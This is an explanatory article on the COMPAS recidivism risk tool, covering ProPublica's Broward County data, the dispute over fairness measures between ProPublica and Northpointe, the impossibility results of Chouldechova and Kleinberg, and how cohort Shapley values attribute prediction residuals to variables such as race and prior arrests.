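# Explaining over- and under-prediction of risk by attributing residuals to input variables: the COMPAS case

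## What is COMPAS, and what is a prediction residual?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that scores people in the US criminal justice system for their risk of reoffending. The company Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed it in 1998. Judges, jail staff, and probation and parole officers consult its scores when deciding whom to release, how closely to supervise someone and which programmes to offer. COMPAS is also a standard test case in research on algorithmic fairness, because in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants and published thousands of its scores from one Florida county, along with records of later arrests.

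Any such tool will be wrong about many people. The residual is the recorded outcome minus the prediction. When a group's residuals average above or below zero, the tool is predicting too little or too much reoffending, respectively, for that group. Statisticians can divide this gap among variables such as race, sex, age and criminal record. How much the division means depends on what the score measures, what the public data contain, and what counts as "the prediction", since a COMPAS score is not a forecast that can be subtracted directly from the outcome.

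### Who uses COMPAS

Northpointe's user manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), lists forty-one scales. A few predict general recidivism, violent recidivism, or misconduct before trial. Most describe needs, such as substance abuse or unstable housing, so that an officer can plan treatment. Each agency chooses which scales to use. In one example from the manual, pretrial staff run only the scales for failure to appear in court, while probation officers run the recidivism scales first and save the full assessment for people who score moderate or high.

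COMPAS is still used in hundreds of US jurisdictions, according to Severson's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026). Hoodline (2026) reported that California's corrections department has confirmed using COMPAS and related tools to shape rehabilitation plans and parole supervision. The confirmation came with a state inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026), which lists six high-risk systems in use. California had failed to report some of its systems the year before, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), so a missing entry in an official list is weak evidence that an agency has no such tool. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections says in its reentry report for fiscal 2025 that it uses COMPAS from intake onwards, and that the tool affects both programme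 enrolment and supervision.

The New Mexico jail that Severson studied uses COMPAS to predict misconduct in custody rather than a new arrest after release. Staff run it within 72 hours of admission to help choose one of nine custody levels, and they overrode its recommendation in about 4.8 per cent of cases. The work on residuals uses the general recidivism scale, which Northpointe built to predict a new misdemeanor or felony offence within two years of the assessment. Findings about one COMPAS scale in one setting may not apply to another scale or setting.

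### From answers to a decile score

The full COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions. *Machine Bias*, by ProPublica, explains that defendants answer some of them and staff fill in the rest from criminal records. Most of the answers are not used to calculate the risk score. When researchers wrote that COMPAS had 137 inputs, equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority are needs items and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Northpointe's manual gives 25 items for the general recidivism scale. Both counts could be right if some inputs combine several items, as in the violent recidivism scale, where one of the five inputs, history of violence, is itself a nine-item scale. According to the manual, the main components of the general scale are prior criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency.

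Race is not an input to COMPAS. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) points out that ProPublica acknowledged this. The scores can still differ by race. Criminal history, for instance, may act as a proxy variable, meaning one that carries information about a protected attribute because the two are associated.

The software uses a linear equation to turn the inputs into a raw score. For the violent scale, Northpointe has published the form of this equation, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, but has kept the weights secret. Raw scores on the general scale ranged from −2.84 to 1.87, with a mean of −0.29, among the 7,381 people in Northpointe's composite norm group, the tool's reference population. Because they can be negative or greater than 1, these scores can't be read as probabilities.

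To make raw scores easier to interpret, Northpointe ranks the norm group by raw score and divides the ranking into ten roughly equal parts, numbered 1 to 10. A person's decile score is the number of the part their raw score falls in. On the composite norms, decile 5 covers raw scores above −0.40 and up to −0.20, so a score of −0.3 falls in decile 5. Scores above 0.60 fall in decile 10. Northpointe labels deciles 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

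A decile of 8 means that the person's raw score is higher than that of about 70 per cent of the norm group, not that the person has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. Agencies can choose among eight norm groups, split by sex and by setting (prison or parole, jail, probation, or a composite), and the same raw score can fall into different deciles depending on the choice. Northpointe acknowledges in the manual that a low decile on the violence scale would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence if the norm group consisted of highly violent offenders.

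### The Broward County file

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica assembled its data. Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial, so ProPublica kept only the 11,757 people assessed at that stage. It then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth.

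The outcome is a new arrest within two years. ProPublica counted a criminal offence that led to a jail booking and was committed after the offence behind the COMPAS assessment. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations and arrests for failing to appear in court. An arrest is not the same as an offence, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a data error in the two-year file. Both problems affect the residuals, because a residual is the difference between the recorded outcome and the prediction.

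Three samples recur in the literature on this file. The first contains the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. The second contains the 6,172 of them for whom ProPublica could also find the criminal case that went with the assessment, normally by looking for an arrest or charge within 30 days of it. Researchers usually analyse this second sample, which has 4,997 men and 1,175 women, and in which 2,809 people (45.5 per cent) count as reoffending. The third, used by Mase and colleagues, contains the 5,278 people in the second sample who are Black (3,175) or White (2,103).

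The two-year file has 53 columns, according to the online case study *Predicting Crime*. An analysis of residuals needs only the decile score, the two-year outcome, and each person's race, sex, age, number of priors and type of charge (felony or misdemeanor). Some of these are not clear-cut. Mase and colleagues describe the priors as arrests in their 2023 paper and as convictions in an earlier version. The race column holds the sheriff's office's own classification, which treats Hispanic as a race alongside Black and White. Bao, Zhou and colleagues criticise this choice in *It's COMPASlicated*.

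The file does not contain the formula, so nobody can change one fact about a defendant and recompute the score. It also omits many of the inputs. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes factors such as education level and whether the defendant has a job, and the manual also lists criminal associates and drug involvement. The variables available to an outside analyst are mostly demographic details and a summary of the criminal record. Outsiders have tried to reconstruct the formula from the available data, but an analysis of residuals does not need the formula because it uses only each person's outcome and prediction.

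### Residuals from a yes/no label

The recorded outcome $y$ is 1 for a person who reoffended within two years and 0 for one who did not. The residual is $y - \hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction.

COMPAS supplies a decile, and subtracting a decile of 7 from an outcome of 1 gives nothing useful. The decile is therefore usually converted to a label, "yes" ($\hat{y} = 1$) for everyone at decile 5 or above and "no" ($\hat{y} = 0$) for everyone else. ProPublica chose this cutoff because, according to Northpointe's manual, medium and high scores get more attention from supervision agencies than low ones. Mase and colleagues use the same cutoff. "High risk" under this label therefore includes people whom Northpointe would call medium risk.

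The residual can then take only three values. It is +1 for a person labelled low who reoffends (a false negative), −1 for a person labelled high who does not reoffend (a false positive), and 0 for everyone whose label was correct. ProPublica's counts for all 7,214 defendants show how many fall into each cell.

| | Labelled low (deciles 1–4) | Labelled high (deciles 5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
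| Did not reoffend | 2,681 (residual 0) | 1,282 (residual −1) | 3,963 |
| Reoffended | 1,216 (residual +1) | 2,035 (residual 0) | 3,251 |
| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

Four standard measures come from the same table, and they differ mainly in whom they count in the denominator.

- The base rate is the share of the whole group recorded as reoffending: 3,251 of 7,214, or 45.1 per cent.
- The false positive rate looks only at people who did not reoffend and takes the share labelled high: 1,282 of 3,963, or 32.3 per cent.
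- The false negative rate looks only at people who did reoffend and takes the share labelled low: 1,216 of 3,251, or 37.4 per cent.
- The positive predictive value looks only at people labelled high and takes the share who reoffended: 2,035 of 3,317, or 61.4 per cent.

The average residual over all 7,214 people is (1,216 − 1,282) / 7,214, or about −0.009. It also equals the base rate, 45.1 per cent, minus the share labelled high, 46.0 per cent. A negative average means the labels over-predicted recorded reoffending, and a positive average means they under-predicted it. The average is close to zero in this table because the two kinds of error almost cancel out.

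The label was wrong for 2,498 people, more than a third of the total, but the average residual is still close to zero because errors in opposite directions almost cancel. The average shows whether errors go more in one direction than the other, not how many there are. It is therefore reasonable to use for comparing groups, but a poor way to judge the score overall.

The label also depends on the threshold the analyst chooses. If a defendant at decile 6 does not reoffend, the residual is −1 with a threshold of 5. With a threshold of 8, which counts only Northpointe's own high band as high risk, the residual for the same defendant and score is 0. Bao and colleagues list the arbitrary threshold among the known problems with this dataset.

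### Residuals from a probability

The other approach keeps all ten deciles and assigns a probability to each. Northpointe's deciles are only ranks, so the analyst has to get the probabilities from the data. The analyst calculates the share of people in each decile who reoffended and uses that share as the prediction for everyone in the decile.

Suppose that 600 people are at decile 7 and 330 of them reoffend (these numbers are invented). The reoffending rate is 0.55, so each person gets $\hat{y} = 0.55$. Those who reoffended have a residual of 1 − 0.55 = +0.45, and those who did not have a residual of 0 − 0.55 = −0.55. Residuals of this kind can range from −1 to 1. They are almost never 0, even when the probability is exactly right, because each outcome is coded as 1 or 0. One person's residual is therefore not evidence that the tool erred about that person. Northpointe makes a similar point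 in the manual, describing risk assessment as a way to identify groups of higher-risk offenders and "not about prediction at the individual level".

The residuals in the example add up to zero (330 × 0.45 equals 270 × 0.55), as they will at every decile, because the analyst calculated each decile's reoffending rate from the same people. There cannot, therefore, be over-prediction for the sample as a whole, but average residuals can still differ between groups. If men at decile 7 reoffend more often than women at decile 7, the men's average residual there will be positive and the women's negative.

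These probabilities describe Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and are not Northpointe's own. The rate at a given decile could well be higher or lower elsewhere, but higher deciles still seem to have higher rates. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) studied 16,303 probation cases from 2009 and found that the rearrest rate rose with each decile.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the same share reoffends in every group. In *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) take this definition from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. If the score is a probability, that share must also match the score, so about 55 per cent of people given 0.55 should reoffend. A decile score can meet only the first requirement because it isn't a probability.

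The label can serve as a score with two values. In the table, 61.4 per cent of the people labelled high reoffended, as did 31.2 per cent of those labelled low (1,216 of 3,897). The label would be calibrated across men and women if each of these percentages were the same for both sexes. Equal positive predictive values would mean only that the first percentage, for people labelled high, was the same.

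If the probabilities are calibrated within a group, the average outcome at each decile equals the predicted probability, so the group's average probability residual is zero. The average label residual can still be far from zero. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated for two groups, with 40 per cent of people at decile 4 and 55 per cent at decile 6 reoffending in either group. Everyone in the first group is at decile 6 and everyone in the second is at decile 4. Both groups have an average probability residual of zero, but the first group's average label residual is 0.55 − 1 = −0.45, which is heavy over-prediction, and the second's is 0.40 − 0 = +0.40, which is heavy under-prediction. Each decile has the same reoffending rate in both groups, so the whole gap comes from rounding 0.55 up to "yes" and 0.40 down to "no".

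## What did ProPublica and Northpointe disagree about?

ProPublica published *Machine Bias* on 23 May 2016. The article reported that the yes/no label was wrong about Black and White defendants roughly equally often, but that its errors tended to overstate risk for Black defendants and understate it for White defendants. Northpointe replied that a high label was about equally likely to be right whatever the defendant's race. Both claims are true of the Broward County data. The two sides used different standards of fairness, and an imperfect score cannot fully meet both when the two groups have different base rates.

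### ProPublica's findings

ProPublica sorted the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up by race, label and outcome. These are its counts for the two largest groups and the rates calculated from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, labelled low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, labelled low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, labelled high | 1,369 | 505 |
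| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be labelled high risk. White defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to be labelled low risk. When ProPublica counted only deciles 8 to 10 as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for White defendants, but the ratio between them grew to about three to one.

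To check whether Black defendants scored higher because of their ages or criminal records, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of a yes/no result, in this case a score of 5 or more. The model controlled for age, sex, number of priors, type of charge and whether the person went on to reoffend. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. That figure applies to the model's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no priors who faces a felony charge and does not reoffend. Based on the published coefficients, his chance of scoring 5 or more is about 18 per cent if he is White and 26 per cent if he is Black. The relative difference is smaller for people with long records, who are likely to score high whatever their race.

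In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova ran a similar regression using only people who did not reoffend. Among them, the odds of a high label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Controlling for age, sex, priors and charge reduced the ratio to 1.7. Differences in those variables therefore account for only part of the gap in false positive rates.

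### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias outright. William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan wrote the company's 37-page technical critique, which defended COMPAS on two standards they called accuracy equity and predictive parity.

Predictive parity means that the positive predictive value is the same in every group. Northpointe could take its evidence from ProPublica's own results. Among defendants with a high label, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of White defendants reoffended, so by this measure the label was slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

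Accuracy equity means that a score ranks defendants by risk equally well in each group. The measure is how often a person who reoffended had a higher score than a person who did not, where 50 per cent is no better than chance. ProPublica's version, which also accounts for the time to rearrest, came to 62.5 per cent for White defendants and 62.3 per cent for Black defendants. An earlier Northpointe study had found 69 and 67 per cent. By these figures, COMPAS is a moderate predictor and about equally good for both groups.

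Northpointe also objected to false positive rates as a measure. It argued that a judge or jail officer knows a defendant's score but not what the defendant will do, so a statistic about people who turned out not to reoffend cannot guide the decision. ProPublica quoted the company as saying that such figures were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". Northpointe attributed the gap in error rates to the two groups' different score distributions, which an unbiased scoring rule would also produce if one group had a higher rate of rearrest.

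### Does race add anything once the score is known?

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp wrote a second reply, from outside the company, titled *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They applied a test of bias from educational and psychological measurement. Researchers in that field check whether a given test score predicts the same later performance in every group. If students from two groups with the same admissions score later earn different grades, the admissions test has predictive bias. A difference in the groups' average scores does not by itself show bias, because their later performance may differ in the same way.

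The equivalent question for COMPAS is whether Black and White defendants with the same decile score are rearrested at the same rate. Flores and colleagues used data on the 5,278 Black and White defendants for whom ProPublica had case information to fit four logistic regressions of rearrest within two years.

- With only age, sex and race in the model, the odds of rearrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.
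- With age, sex and the decile score but not race, each extra decile multiplied the odds by 1.30.
- With race added to that model, the ratio for Black defendants was 1.09, which was not statistically different from 1.
- The last model also let the effect of a decile vary by race. The ratio for this interaction was 0.99, so an extra decile meant almost the same thing in both groups.

Adding race to a model that already contained the score hardly improved the prediction. The model's chi-square statistic, a measure of fit, rose by 1.71, from 804.42 to 806.13, less than the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5 per cent level. Adding the interaction between race and the score raised it by only another 0.06. Flores and colleagues concluded that they had found no evidence of racial bias in COMPAS's predictions.

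A null result like this does not prove that there is no difference, but it suggests that any difference is modest. The published fit statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the race ratio of roughly 0.96 to 1.24. At the upper end, a Black defendant would have about a 55 per cent chance of rearrest where a White defendant of the same age, sex and decile had a 50 per cent chance. If there is a difference, Black defendants are probably rearrested slightly more often than White defendants with the same score, which is the opposite of what ProPublica's story suggests. The raw rearrest rates are also higher for Black defendants, at 35 against 29 per cent in the low band, 56 against 53 in the medium band and 75 against 73 in the high band.

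The test is also narrower than the question of whether COMPAS is fair. It treats rearrest as the correct measure of reoffending, and a score can pass it while producing very unequal false positive rates, as Flores and colleagues' own tables show. They criticised ProPublica for merging three risk bands into two, and repeated the error analysis with their recommended threshold, which counted only the high band as high risk. The false positive rates were then 14 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for White defendants. Both rates were lower than under ProPublica's threshold, but the ratio between them was larger.

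### ProPublica's answer to its critics

ProPublica stood by its findings in July 2016. It accepted that a group with more rearrests would have more people classed as high risk, but called this "not the whole story". ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered the company's objections one by one and conceded only a small data error, affecting four of 10,985 people in one analysis. Several of its answers are sound. The disparity did persist at the higher threshold, and ProPublica had studied defendants awaiting trial because Broward County mainly used the score for them. Flores and colleagues had objected that the recidivism scales were not designed for people at that stage, but that objection applies to the county's practice as much as to ProPublica's study.

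ProPublica gave two answers to the charge that it had ignored base rates. The first was its regression, which controlled for whether each person reoffended. The regression helps show that Black defendants scored higher than White defendants with similar recorded characteristics and the same outcome, but it does not test whether Black and White defendants with the same score are equally likely to reoffend.

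The other answer used likelihood ratios, the share of reoffenders with a high label divided by the share of non-reoffenders with one. The ratio was 2.23 for White defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. Its own table shows the opposite: 59 per cent of White defendants with a high label reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of Black defendants. The likelihood ratio is the number by which a high label multiplies the odds of reoffending. For White defendants the odds started at 0.65 (966 reoffended and 1,488 did not), and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45, or 59 per cent. For Black defendants the odds started at 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70, or 63 per cent. A high label is stronger evidence about a White defendant, but the resulting risk is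 slightly lower because the starting odds were lower.

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, a follow-up from later in 2016, contains a similar slip. It says that White defendants labelled low risk were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with comparably low scores. In fact, 29 per cent of White defendants labelled low risk reoffended, compared with 35 per cent of Black defendants with that label. ProPublica had found that White *reoffenders* were more likely than Black reoffenders to have been labelled low risk. The two statements are easy to confuse because both describe the same 461 White defendants, first as a share of White defendants labelled low risk and then as a share of White defendants who reoffended.

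### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are tied together by an equation. Write $p$ for a group's base rate, PPV for its positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

The equation follows from the definitions. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them have a high label. For every correct high label there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, so multiplying $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ by this ratio gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

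ProPublica's counts confirm it:

- For Black defendants, $p$ = 0.514, PPV = 0.630 and FNR = 0.280. The three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, and their product is 0.448.
- For White defendants, $p$ = 0.394, PPV = 0.591 and FNR = 0.477. The three factors are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, and their product is 0.235.

Suppose that Northpointe's standard held exactly, so that both groups had the same positive predictive value (PPV), and that their false negative rates (FNR) were also equal. The second and third factors would then be the same for both groups, but the first would still be 1.059 for Black defendants and 0.649 for White defendants, so the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be 1.63 times the rate for White defendants. For instance, with a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.40 in each group, the false positive rates would be 42 and 26 per cent. No choice of inputs or weights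 can change this ratio while the base rates stay as they are, unless the score makes no false positive errors.

Chouldechova set out three options, each of which leaves a different measure unequal between Black and White defendants. The first equalises predictive values and false positive rates but leaves false negative rates unequal. In Broward County, lowering the Black false positive rate to the White one in this way would mean labelling about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders low risk, up from 28 per cent. The second equalises predictive values and false negative rates but leaves false positive rates unequal. The third equalises both error rates but leaves predictive values unequal, for example by using a different threshold for each race. Chouldechova tried this kind of adjustment on the Broward data, and ProPublica reported that the positive predictive value stayed at 59 per cent for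 White defendants and rose from 63 to 69 per cent for Black defendants.

The third option reduces accuracy less than the first does, but it can give two people with the same score different labels because of their race. Chouldechova acknowledged to ProPublica that creating equal outcomes would require treating people differently.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for scores that are probabilities instead of yes/no labels. Such a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The score must be calibrated in each group, people who reoffend must have the same average score in every group, and people who do not reoffend must also have the same average score in every group.

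The core of the proof is short. If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate. Let $x$ be the average score of people who do not reoffend and $y$ the average score of people who do. Then $(1-p)x + py = p$, which rearranges to

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y).$$

If both groups have the same $x$ and the same $y$ but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when $y = 1$ and $x = 0$. Every reoffender would then have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to scores produced by any method, including a judge's probability estimates.

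### The case for each standard

The mathematics shows that there is a choice but not how to make it. In an October Washington Post article, Corbett-Davies et al. (2016) described the heart of the dispute as "a subtle ethical question" about what fairness means.

One argument for Northpointe's standard is that it lets a judge read the same score in the same way for every defendant, regardless of race. If a high label meant a 63 per cent chance of rearrest for Black defendants and a 40 per cent chance for White defendants, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the label differently depending on race. Kleinberg and colleagues defend calibration because it removes this incentive. Equalising error rates by moving the thresholds would also leave some people labelled low risk who were more likely to be rearrested than others labelled high risk. This would put potential victims at greater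 risk and be hard to justify to the defendants labelled high risk.

The case for ProPublica's standard starts with defendants who would not have reoffended. Among them, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to get a high label, and had done nothing to deserve it. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who co-wrote a proposal to require equal error rates, told ProPublica that without this requirement one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Chouldechova expressed the harm as a formula. If a high label brings a heavier penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and White defendants who do not reoffend is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. For example, if a high label meant 30 more days in jail and the gap was 21.4 percentage points, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 6.4 more days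 in jail than White defendants who did not.

How much this matters depends on what the label is used for. Chouldechova limited her argument to scores used to decide penalties, since some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help. A false positive may then put someone on a programme they don't need, while a false negative may exclude someone who would benefit. ProPublica had good reason to count false positives in Broward County, where they could lead to people being detained before trial.

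False positive rates are a weaker guide to whether the score itself treats people differently, because they depend on who else is in the group. Suppose the police arrested enough additional Black people at very low risk to double the number of Black defendants who did not reoffend, and all of those added had low scores. The Black false positive rate would fall from 44.9 to 22.4 per cent, slightly below the White rate. The disparity would disappear even though neither the score nor the treatment of the 805 Black defendants already counted as false positives had changed. ProPublica's figures therefore show an unequal burden on people who did not reoffend, but they don't show that COMPAS gave a Black defendant a higher score than an equally risky White defendant.

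### What the average residual measures

In an online comment on the dispute, ProPublica went a step further and took the higher false positive rate to mean that the score "over predicts" Black defendants' risk. A false positive rate cannot establish this, because it leaves out everyone who reoffended. The average residual can, because it counts errors in both directions. In terms of the two error rates, it is

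$$p \times \text{FNR} - (1-p) \times \text{FPR}.$$

For Black defendants in ProPublica's table, this comes to (532 − 805) / 3,696, or −0.074. For White defendants, it is (461 − 349) / 2,454, or +0.046. So ProPublica's claim was right with the threshold at decile 5. The label predicted about 7 more reoffenders per 100 Black defendants than the records show, and 4 to 5 fewer per 100 White defendants.

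The answer depends on how the prediction is defined. Flores and colleagues' counts for the 5,278-person sample let us compare three definitions. In the last row, each person's prediction is the reoffending rate of everyone in the same risk band, which is 32 per cent for low, 55 for medium and 75 for high.

| What counts as the prediction | Average residual, Black defendants | Average residual, White defendants |
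|---|---|---|
| Label, high from decile 5 | −0.053 | +0.060 |
| Label, high from decile 8 | +0.257 | +0.285 |
| Reoffending rate of the risk band | +0.018 | −0.027 |

With the threshold at 8, the label heavily under-predicts reoffending for both races, even though the false positive rate for Black defendants is almost three times the rate for White defendants. When the prediction is each band's reoffending rate, the residuals have the opposite signs from those in the first row. Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than White defendants in every band, so a shared rate is a little too low for Black defendants and a little too high for White defendants. These residuals are small, and might be smaller with ten deciles instead of three bands, since Black defendants may have had higher scores within each band.

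The over-prediction in the first row comes from rounding the bands' rates up to "yes" or down to "no". About 58 per cent of the Black defendants were in the medium or high band, compared with 33 per cent of the White defendants, so rounding up affected a larger share of the Black defendants and rounding down affected a larger share of the White defendants. Attributing the first row's residuals to race would therefore combine the effect of this rounding with any difference in how well the score predicts for the two groups.

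## How can a residual be divided among input variables?

A group's average residual shows whether predictions are too high or too low for that group, but not which of the group's characteristics are associated with the error. Suppose a tool over-predicts reoffending in a group whose members also tend to be young and have long records. The error might be associated with group membership, age, record or some mixture of them. If an analyst considers these variables one at a time, how much of the error each seems to account for depends on which others the analyst has already considered. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, addresses this by averaging each variable's contribution over every possible order.

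### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide what a team produces among its members. It requires knowing what every smaller team would have produced. Write $v(u)$ for the value that a team $u$ produces. When member $j$ joins, the value changes by $v(u \cup \{j\}) - v(u)$. This increment depends on who is already there, since a second electrician usually adds less to a building crew than the first did. Shapley's solution amounts to assembling the team one member at a time in every possible order, recording what each member adds on joining, and averaging. For a team of $d$ members, member $j$'s share is

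$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{u \subseteq -j}\binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1}\big[v(u\cup\{j\})-v(u)\big].$$

The sum runs over every team $u$ that does not include $j$, and $|u|$ is the number of people in that team. The binomial coefficient is the number of teams of that size that do not include $j$. The formula therefore averages $j$'s increments over all teams of a given size, then averages the results over the $d$ possible sizes.

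Three members can join in six orders. Member 1 joins first in two of them, last in two, second after member 2 in one, and second after member 3 in one. Its four possible increments therefore get weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, respectively. With two members, each member's share is the average of its increments from joining first and joining second.

The rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

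- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the whole amount to be divided, which is the full team's value minus the value of the empty team.
- **Dummy.** A member who adds nothing to any team gets nothing.
- **Symmetry.** Two members who add the same amount to every team get equal shares.
- **Additivity.** If the value of every team is the sum of its values in two separate games, each member's share is the sum of that member's shares in the two games.

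Shapley's own paper had three axioms because he used a stronger condition that implies both efficiency and dummy (*Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering*, 2024). Mase and colleagues find dummy and symmetry compelling but additivity, which is the axiom that matters most for residuals, more debatable.

To use the rule on data, an analyst treats the variables as the team members and calls each variable's share its attribution. The analyst must then decide what $v(u)$ means when $u$ is a set of variables, such as age and sex. The axioms don't settle this, and different choices can give very different attributions from the same data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between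 two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Cohort Shapley

The version used on COMPAS is the cohort Shapley value, which Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, introduced. A set of variables gets its value from the people who match a given person on those variables. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pick a person, the target, and a list of variables.
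2. For each subset of the variables, collect everyone in the data who matches the target on all the variables in that subset. These people are the cohort. They may or may not match the target on the other variables.
3. Take the average residual in each cohort.
4. Put these averages into the Shapley formula as the values $v(u)$.

In symbols, if $C_u$ is the cohort that matches the target on the variables in $u$, then

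$$v(u) = \frac{1}{|C_u|}\sum_{i \in C_u}(y_i - \hat{y}_i).$$

For the empty subset, the cohort is the whole dataset. Adding a variable removes the people who differ from the target on that variable, and the variable gets a large attribution if these removals change the average a lot. Every cohort includes the target, so none is empty.

Mase and colleagues describe this procedure as changing what is known about the target instead of changing the target's data. For example, the analyst starts with the average for everyone, learns that the target is a woman, and moves to the average for women. The procedure requires only each person's variables, outcome and prediction, so it works for a proprietary tool such as COMPAS.

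The efficiency axiom requires the attributions to add up to the average residual in the smallest cohort minus the average residual for everyone. They therefore explain why the average residual for people like the target differs from the overall average, rather than explaining the target's own residual. Two people with the same recorded characteristics get the same attributions, even if one reoffended and the other did not. The smallest cohort's average equals the target's own residual only when nobody else matches the target on every variable.

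### A worked example

In an invented example, 100 people each belong to group A or group B, and some have prior arrests. A model labels everyone with prior arrests high risk and everyone else low risk. It does not use group membership.

| | People | Label | Reoffending rate | Number who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, priors | 30 | 1 | 0.60 | 18 |
| Group A, no priors | 20 | 0 | 0.30 | 6 |
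| Group B, priors | 20 | 1 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Group B, no priors | 30 | 0 | 0.30 | 9 |

Let the target be someone in group A with priors. Two variables give four subsets and so four cohorts.

| Cohort matches the target on | People | Average prediction | Average outcome | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Group | 50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Priors | 50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | −0.32 |
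| Group and priors | 30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

The two variables can come in either order. If group comes first, it moves the average residual from −0.01 to −0.12, a change of −0.11. If group comes after priors, it moves the average from −0.32 to −0.40, a change of −0.08. The attribution to group is the average of these changes, −0.095. For priors, the changes are −0.31 and −0.28, so the attribution is −0.295. The same arithmetic on the other two columns gives the attributions for the prediction and the outcome.

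| | Group | Priors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +0.05 | +0.45 | +0.50 |
| Outcome | −0.045 | +0.155 | +0.11 |
| Residual | −0.095 | −0.295 | −0.39 |

In each column, the attribution for the residual equals the attribution for the outcome minus the attribution for the prediction, because Shapley values are additive. In every cohort, the average residual is the average outcome minus the average prediction. The Shapley formula only multiplies these averages by fixed weights and adds them up, so the same subtraction holds for the attributions.

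This shows where an attribution comes from. Of the −0.095 attributed to group, −0.05 comes from the predictions. Learning that someone is in group A raises the expected label, because 60 per cent of group A have priors, compared with 50 per cent of everyone. The other −0.045 comes from the outcomes, mostly because people with priors reoffend less often in group A (60 per cent) than overall (68 per cent).

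The choice of prediction matters here as much as it did for the average residuals. If the yes/no labels are replaced with predicted probabilities equal to the actual reoffending rate for each label, 0.68 for everyone with priors and 0.30 for everyone without, the attribution to priors shrinks from −0.295 to −0.016, while the attribution to group falls only from −0.095 to −0.064. Rounding 0.68 up to 1 and 0.30 down to 0 therefore accounts for nearly all of the attribution to priors but only about a third of the attribution to group.

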